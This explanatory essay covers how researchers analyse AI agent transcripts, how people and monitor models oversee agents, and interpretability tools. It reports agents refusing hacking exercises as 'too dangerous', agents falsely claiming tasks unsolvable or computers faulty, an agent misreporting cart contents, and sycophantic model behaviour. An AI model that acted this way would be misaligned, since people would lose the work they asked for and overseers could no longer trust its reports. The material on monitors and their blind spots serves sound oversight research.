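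Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a query picks the tasks on which the newer model did worse, and a language model then compares its failed runs with the older model's successful ones. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page with a profile of Transluce, reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit.

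This changes what the lower score means, because a developer might respond to slowness by telling the model how long it has. But time-outs may not explain the whole difference. They rose by 20 points while the score fell by only 6.5, so probably either many of the additional time-outs occurred in runs that would have failed anyway, or the newer model did better on the runs it finished. Rerunning both models with a longer limit would test the time-out explanation.

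Transluce's documentation recommends asking a language model to compare two transcripts only to propose hypotheses, not to validate them, because the model will probably name a difference even if there isn't a valid one. To find out whether one model spends less time exploring files than another, for example, an evaluator should have the language model measure this in each transcript separately and then compare the measurements.

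### Seven steps for analysing transcripts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Users write scanners, which are functions that each look for one signal in a transcript and report what they find. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

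Dubois and colleagues, from the institute and several other organisations that evaluate AI, published a seven-step procedure for this work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributed lessons from finding and fixing cheating in its own evaluations, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains.

The procedure's main example is an evaluation in which agents scored lower than expected on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The table shows how the steps correspond to the stages of sensemaking.

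| Step | In the example | Part of sensemaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether the evaluation worked as intended | Setting the target task |
| 2. Prepare a database | Remove incomplete runs and standardize the records | Foraging |
| 3. Explore the transcripts | Notice agents declining steps as "too dangerous" | Foraging and surprise |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals cause the failures | Forming a hypothesis |
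| 5. Develop a scanner | Define four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal | Building a schema |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare its labels with a person's | Checking how well the data fit the schema |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model, or rerun the affected tasks | Assessing the hypothesis |

Dubois and colleagues warn against skipping the third step. Since nobody can read every transcript, they suggest choosing ones likely to be informative, such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps or failed on easy tasks after solving hard ones. Reading the five turns before and after an interesting moment can be more useful than reading the whole run.

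Researchers first tried to find refusals with a program that searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The program found a few but missed others because models refused in many different ways. The researchers then wrote grading instructions for a language model and tried them on ten transcripts, then twenty. Sometimes the language model started to solve the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its role in the instructions.

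The steps don't always run in order. While validating the scanner, the team found agents that had given up, claiming that an exercise was unsolvable or that their computer was faulty. No category clearly covered this, so the team widened its definition of indirect refusal. In the terms of the 1993 learning loop, these runs were residue that led the team to change its schema. Dubois and colleagues also suggest giving scanners an "other" category with a written explanation, which makes such residue easy to find.

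Agents might refuse just as often in successful runs as in failed ones, so counting refusals can't show that they lowered the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on several benchmarks, addresses this by listing how often each problem occurs in both kinds of run.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

To validate a scanner, people label some of the transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the scanner's. Suppose a scanner looks for refusals in 1,000 transcripts, with these results:

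| | Refusal | No refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Scanner doesn't flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a refusal, here 40/60, or about 67%. Recall is the share of refusals that the scanner flags, here 40/50, or 80%. The scanner's accuracy is 97%, but that is almost useless because a scanner that never flagged anything would score 95%.

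Precision and recall can also correct the count. Multiplying the 60 flags by the precision and dividing by the recall gives 50, the true number of refusals.

Precision is easy to measure, because people only need to read the 60 flagged transcripts. To measure recall, they also have to look for refusals among the other 940. If they read 100 of these at random, they should expect to find about one refusal. They may well find none, and by the rule of three, the scanner could then have missed refusals in about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or roughly 28. Recall could therefore be as low as 59%.

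The refusal scanner in the seven-step paper was validated on 400 samples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether there was a refusal, and it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. But refusals are easier to judge than most behaviours, and a researcher working on the scanner supplied the labels. The paper also names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, which matters because Dubois and colleagues say that people must validate a scanner again when they change its model. For more subjective behaviours, such as harmfulness, they recommend several human raters who can't see the scanner's answers.

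### What AI judges get wrong

Most evidence about AI judges of transcripts concerns precision. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent to flag runs on three benchmarks and checked some of the flagged runs by hand. The flags were right 87% of the time in a sample of 49, 94% in a sample of 36, and 100% in a sample of 31. These results are encouraging, given that Meng and colleagues had warned earlier the same year that Docent's summaries often contained false positives.

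*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* did not measure recall because the transcripts were too long and complex to search for missed problems. It did compare two judging models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on one rubric. Their agreement was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement can't replace recall, because both models may miss the same problems.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) did look for missed problems and found many. It examined an agent that takes orders for food and drink companies in South-East Asia, along with the AI judge that monitored its conversations. People also reviewed the transcripts exhaustively. In one batch they identified nine recurring patterns of problems, and the judge had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 rounds, the judge flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge's recall fell as problems spread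 over more turns of the conversation.

This was one judge in one product, and a better model or rubric might have caught more. But problems that span many turns also make transcripts hard for people to read. An agent might confirm one order early in a conversation and submit a different one later, though neither message is wrong on its own. Dubois and colleagues report that language models also often overlook material in the middle of long texts. They recommend splitting transcripts into smaller pieces, but a judge that sees one piece at a time can't detect a contradiction between two of them. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on reliability as an open question.

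AI judges can also be better than people. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators each evaluated AI-written notes on 522 customer support cases. They gave yes-or-no answers on whether the notes covered the customer's issue, included what the support worker had promised and were true to the conversation. Scored against an expert's labels, GPT-4o did better than the annotators' majority vote on almost every measure, and it was about 15 times as fast.

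The contrast with the ordering agent suggests that how far evaluators can trust a judge depends heavily on the type of question. In the customer support study, the judge had three specific things to check and a short note to compare with each conversation. The ordering agent's judge had to find problems that could take many forms. Evaluators can probably trust a scanner more for a narrow question such as "Did the agent try to use a program that wasn't installed?" than for "Did anything go wrong?", though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

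### When the saving disappears

In the 1993 cost equation of Russell and colleagues, finding data and encoding it account for most of the work. A scanner takes over much of both, but people then have to check its results. The equation has no term for this, because the Xerox team did its own reading. Adding one gives:

*C*(total) = *C*(target task) + *C*(finding a representation) + *C*(encoding) + *C*(finding data) + *C*(checking the assistant)

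The table below applies this to the 1,000 transcripts in the refusal example, with invented numbers for how long a person spends on each part. The transcripts are short, so reading one takes 12 minutes and labelling it takes 3.

| Hours of a person's time | By hand | With a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Target task: writing the report | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a representation: defining the categories | 10 | 15 |
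| Encoding: labelling the transcripts | 50 | 0 |
| Finding data: reading, or setting up the scanner | 200 | 5 |
| Checking the assistant | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 265 | 55 |

The 30 hours of checking consist of 5 hours on the 60 flagged transcripts and 25 hours on a random 100 of the others. Each flag takes only 5 minutes to check because the scanner cites the relevant passage. A missed refusal has no citation, so the person has to read each unflagged transcript in full to look for one. Citations therefore greatly reduce the time needed to measure precision, but not recall.

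In this example, the saving shrinks as the person checks more of the unflagged transcripts. It disappears if they read all 940, because checking then takes 240 hours and the total is 265, the same as by hand.

A small collection can have the same effect. Doing everything by hand for 100 transcripts takes 40 hours. If the scanner flags 6 of them, using it and reading the other 94 takes 49 hours. The person could read fewer unflagged transcripts, but would learn less about what the scanner missed. In a large collection, the number of transcripts a person must read for a given level of confidence depends little on the collection's size, so a scanner saves more time as the collection grows.

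A scanner also saves much less time when the failures are rare and serious. To be 95% confident that it misses a behaviour in fewer than one in 300 unflagged transcripts of a certain kind, a person must read about 900 of them without finding the behaviour. At 15 minutes each, that takes 225 hours. The person doesn't have to repeat this reading for later collections as long as the scanner and the kind of transcript stay the same.

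The equation counts only time, so a bad scanner can look efficient. An evaluator who checked only the flags from the judge that flagged nothing in 100 rounds would have spent almost no time and missed all 23 defects. An evaluator should therefore decide how many unflagged transcripts to read before seeing how many the scanner has flagged.

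## Checking the work of an AI agent

An auditor sets out to find failures, chooses the tests and can run as many as time allows. Someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices wants the prices and isn't looking for failures. This user has a single result, often comes back to it after doing something else, and has a few minutes to decide whether to rely on it. They may not know what a correct result looks like, because they asked the agent for prices they didn't already know. Doing the whole task again would show whether the result is correct, but then the agent would have saved no time.

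The interface shows the user an account of the agent's steps, called a trace, which is often a selection from or summary of the full transcript. Bansal and colleagues list twelve communication challenges, one of which is how users can verify what an agent did. Experiments with web agents and coding agents have tested several ways to do this.

### Errors that users missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code. The system's trace lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible steps.

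In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company had the agent work on three tasks at once. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

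In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace's report that the agent had added three items, but the cart held only two.

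Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which may have been sensible. Several changed what they wanted after seeing results, for example by adding dishes after seeing the menu. A program that compares the result only with the original request would miss such changes.

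These figures show that people with access to a detailed trace can miss errors that change the answer. They don't measure how often agents fail in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense it. A flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary briefly explains the answer, and clicking an underlined phrase opens the screenshot it is based on. A specification lists the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent met. Below them, it lists the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium task, one assumption would be that the family doesn't live in Washington State.

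Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three finished tasks. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three.

| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but people using it were the slowest and went back to the full trace most often. Some felt lost without the order of events. The accuracy figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgments. Each design also had its own tasks, and the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find.

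### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is correct, because agents often follow one when they get the answer wrong. An agent that opens the aquarium's website, looks up prices, multiplies them and subtracts has a sensible plan whether or not it invented the child's price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a correct answer and 85% of runs with a wrong one. Seeing a reasonable process then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. An unreasonable process is stronger evidence. It occurs in 5% of the correct runs and 15%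 of the wrong ones, so it triples the odds of an error.

This fits how participants used the process when they did catch errors. One participant noticed that the agent had to find reviews by people with children but had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. A missing step is a good reason to reject an answer. But a flowchart makes it easy to see that every step is present while hiding how well the agent carried out each one, so completeness alone is a poor reason to accept an answer.

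Visible evidence had a similar effect. Participants accepted wrong answers because the interface showed something in support of each criterion, sometimes without opening all the screenshots. A trace can therefore encourage confirmation bias even in a user with no stake in the answer, because the agent selected the evidence while assembling support for its answer. One participant said of citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through." If the agent never opened a better source, the user won't find it in the trace.

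### Faster checks and more confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't tell, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

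The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

*g* = *J* · (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is their combined standard deviation, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters most in small samples. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

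| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the saving of 41 seconds may be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat several judgments by one person as if they came from different people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Confirming either effect would require a bigger study.

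The accuracy result is more discouraging than the small gain suggests, because the new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. They made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary trace. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting answers that were right.

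Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Ticks based on an independent check would have been better evidence, but users can't tell from a tick whether there was one. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent could multiply correctly but use an invented price for the child.

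Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life. Error detection outside the laboratory could therefore be worse than 13 in 24.

### Silent defects in code

Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, which gives them evidence that the aquarium visitor lacks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it run and review the result. But they have trouble reviewing code they didn't write, and one shortcut they use is to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

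*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that shortcut fails. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, two under each condition in the table. A silent defect is an error that the available checks don't reveal. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

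| Agent's code | Provided checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | There was no defect to find |
| Silent defect | Passed | Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%) |
| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment pointing out the problem | Participants readily identified the defect |

Participants' success with visible failures is weak evidence of vigilance, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed. With silent defects, they had to become suspicious on their own, and most didn't. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so the ratings were almost useless as a warning.

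The 39% applies to these six defects, which varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed an error in a billing program, but only one fixed a program that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the fix rate.

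People seem to be considerably better at recognizing correct work than at catching errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to assess assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers were right on 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The Magentic-UI participants likewise accepted nearly all the correct answers but caught about half of the wrong ones.

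### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully users think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect in the agent's work.

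In the billing task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A user could rerun the example from the instructions, or ask the agent to check its code, without finding this defect. Testing a cancelled charge addresses a real risk but wouldn't reveal the defect either. Testing an approved charge together with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

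The researchers traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the provided checks | 65 |
| Participant tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The test produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but often without looking for a specific problem. In five tasks, participants had output in front of them that revealed the defect, but they didn't recognize what it meant.

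Counting tests or messages would therefore be a poor way for a company to measure oversight. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. But finding and repairing a defect takes time, so the longer duration is partly a result of success. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably indicate that a participant had missed a defect.

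After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their tests addressed relevant risks, and they were better at recognizing what the results meant. The study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

### Using a second model as a monitor

If people don't know which part of an agent's work to question, another AI model might point it out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) tests this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 software tasks. It measures whether a monitor, a model that reviews an agent's work, can find consequential choices the user hasn't approved and cite the evidence.

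| Set | How the researchers made it | What the monitor should find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They removed requirements from the task description but left the code unchanged | Behaviour that the description no longer specifies, such as how a program scores unanswered questions |
| SilentSwap | They made five changes to each program that its existing tests don't detect | Behaviour that departs from the description, such as accepting similar answers when only exact ones should count |
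| FeedbackTrace | They cut off records of real work sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user went on to question, such as deleting saved data |

The researchers also gave the monitors a sensemaking aid: a schema to read instead of the raw records. A conventional program, with no language model, builds the schema by sorting the records into activities, grouping related activities and linking the groups. For a work session, each activity combines what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied. Every item in the schema includes a reference to its source.

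The next table gives the best score that any of eight models reached on one measure from each set, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Raw records | Organized records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying missing requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Locating the changed code (SilentSwap) | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Citing at least one correct piece of evidence (FeedbackTrace) | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Organizing the records helped most of the models on most measures, but even the best monitors missed a lot. Monitors also did worse on longer sessions. For three models working from raw records, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% among the shortest third to 42% among the longest third.

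The monitors often had the evidence but failed to interpret it. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models that used organized records. The relevant events were in view in every failure in FeedbackTrace and in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures in the other two sets. Better search alone would therefore not fix most of these failures, just as it wouldn't have helped the programmers who overlooked a revealing output.

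False alarms also make a monitor less useful. In a separate test, half of the cases contained a decision worth raising. On work sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the cases with such a decision and 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If 10 of every 100 real sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 5 justified alerts and 14 false ones, and Luna about 9 and 76. Users will probably stop reading alerts that are mostly false.

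FeedbackTrace may also make the task look easier than it is. Its answers come from users' objections, so it leaves out choices that no user noticed, which are the ones people most need a monitor to catch.

The researchers tried the method in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks. In one, a classifier's accuracy rose from 72% to 75% after Codex added training examples. Codex reported the improvement when it worked without the monitoring method, but with the method it found that eight of the 80 new examples came from the data used to measure accuracy, told the user and kept the original version. Codex ran each task only once with the method and once without, so these cases show what is possible but not how often it happens. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they receive such alerts.

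### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use, for three reasons. First, agents produce more than people can follow, and users who have to approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. Second, people who hand over their work lose the practice they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators of highly automated systems are least prepared when they are most needed. Third, developers may use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage users to check even less.

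The evidence is strongest for the loss of attention. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 people reported high trust in unchecked AI summaries after a short session, although the tool made them stop at checkpoints. *Looks Fine to Me* offers weak evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

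The claim about skills rests more on studies of people who used AI to do their work, such as writing essays, than on studies of people who supervised it. A single session also can't show what happens over months. But the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues observed suggests that overseeing an agent can also sharpen people's judgment, at least if they learn what they missed, which they rarely do in ordinary use.

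Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility but don't demonstrate it. Part of it has a precedent in the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released partly because users seemed to like it. That case shows that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that tired overseers were the cause.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that an agent takes actions while a search engine only returns pages, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is their least convincing reply, since participants in the coding study adjusted within an hour or so once they saw their results. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The authors accept that explanations are part of the solution but point out that they require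 attention, which users are losing. The final Magentic-UI study supports this. The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. The authors reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people won't produce such agents. The aquarium task gives another reason to doubt this objection. The ticket price varied by day, and participants disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, so even a perfect agent would have had to ask which one to use.

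Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for employers as well as developers. Tools could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, or present related actions together for a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate the work, have people practise without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure the share of errors that people miss, which ordinary work can't reveal, and give reviewers feedback they otherwise lack. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They haven't tested these measures together. An earlier experiment they cite found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, but that people liked such designs less.

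### Which sensemaking supports carried over

Links from claims to their evidence are useful for checking an agent's work, but less so than in an audit. They help users find the relevant step in a long trace and may make them faster. However, they lead only to what the agent looked at, so users can't rely on them to find what it left out. In an audit, the auditor can follow a link and then run a new, related test.

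Lists of assumptions look more promising. They show users decisions that a summary would hide, and they are easier to check than the final answer. A user may not know whether a saving of $212 is correct, but will know whether the family lives in Washington State. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a side panel that lists choices the user never specified and suggests ideas to explore while the agent is still working. In a study with 16 people, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions during a run, when they could still stop it. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7 with Sidecar. One designer saw questions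 about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent. The study didn't measure whether the finished work contained fewer errors.

Showing the process worked less well for checking an agent's work than for reviewing an audit. A record of an audit is informative because the auditor chose the tests, ideally including some that could prove a hypothesis wrong. An agent chooses its steps to complete the task, so its trace won't necessarily include a comparison that would expose a mistake. In data-frame theory, the trace gives users a ready-made frame before they have formed an expectation that the result could violate.

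Users most lack help with devising a test that would reveal an error, the stage at which most of the programmers' checks fell short. When users ask the agent to check its own code, they also let it decide what might be wrong. A tool could instead propose a specific case, such as a $20 charge with a $20 refund, and ask the user for the right total before running the code. This would combine a targeted test with a prediction, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

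*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some indirect support for asking for the user's answer before showing the agent's. On 122 questions where an AI model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers made people more accurate when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people instead answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An agent's interface could likewise ask the user to look up the child's ticket price on the aquarium's website, and only then show the figure the agent used. The user would then be doing part of the task they had hoped to hand over, so a tool should save such requests for the few steps that most affect the answer.

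## Studying what happens inside a model

Auditors and people who supervise agents can read what they study, whether it is a sentence, a program or a screenshot. Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Nobody can read these directly, so a tool has to translate them first. An auditor might hypothesize that a model ignores a tool's output when the output looks wrong, while an interpretability researcher would hypothesize about which computation causes this, for example whether the model had already worked out its own answer.

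A translation of activations into words is hard to check because the activations are only a list of numbers, whereas someone reading a summary of a transcript can click through to the passage it describes.

### What data scientists made of earlier tools

Some early user studies of explanation tools concerned much simpler models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied two popular tools for explaining predictions based on tables of data. One uses a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can plot each contribution as a curve. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each of a more complex model's predictions among the features. Both tools show how inputs affect predictions and don't examine individual activations, but they raise the same question of whether people can use a translation well.

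The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built six such problems into a task based on US census data from 1994. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as can happen when missing values are filled in carelessly. This change made the model's income predictions jump at age 38.

Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model with one of the tools. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any expression of doubt. Four noticed the problem with age. One participant saw the peak at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

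A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations as everyone else and about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group understood the charts. Depending on the type of chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis represented.

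Most participants accepted explanations they couldn't read. Neither part of the research included people working without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools made anyone's judgment worse.

### Why a plausible explanation is enough

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) uses Weick's theory of sensemaking to explain such results. Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking, one of which is that people look for a plausible account more than an accurate one. They therefore have little reason to keep looking once they find an account that seems plausible.

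In a hypothetical example from the paper, a radiologist uses software that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced the diagnosis. Some of the highlighted areas are in the lungs, which makes sense, but others are marks near the edge of the image that reflect only how the X-ray was taken. The radiologist might assume that the patient coughed and moved, and accept the diagnosis.

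Two of Weick's other properties of sensemaking matter for tool design. Sensemaking is retrospective: people work out what they think by looking back, so an explanation that appears immediately can replace their own. It is also social. For example, one participant in the 2020 study trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". *Sensible AI* suggests that tools should encourage doubt, for instance by showing the features that mattered least or by asking whether a value makes sense.

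The theory fits the findings, but the paper didn't test it, and some of the findings have a simpler explanation. Survey participants spent an average of 44 minutes on the whole task, so many may not have had time to learn to read the charts.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study whose team included Harmanpreet Kaur, suggests that experience changes people's mistakes more than it removes them. The researchers watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, when in fact women were, and then took a single prediction as confirmation. Experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP mainly to check them. But several experts blamed SHAP for problems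 that came from the data or the model, and then relied on it less.

Novices averaged 80.9% on ten questions about the data and the model, and experts averaged 74.2%. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The experts were also fairly new to the field, since nobody in the study was over 30. Designers should still expect some users to believe a tool too readily and others to dismiss it for the wrong reasons.

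### From activations to sentences

Newer tools produce ordinary English instead of charts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs. In agentic interpretability, the target model explains itself in conversation. Here, nobody asks the target model anything. The method uses three copies of the same language model:

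1. The target model reads a text. The researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. This activation is a long list of numbers, *h*.
2. The second copy, called the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy, called the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing *h* and produces its own list of numbers, *ĥ*.
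4. Training compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this easier.

The comparison in step 4 stands in for a correct answer, because nobody knows what the right description of an activation would be. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

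Here E is the average over many activations, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists, and *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is lost when activations are converted to text and back.

A good score could be misleading if the two copies developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

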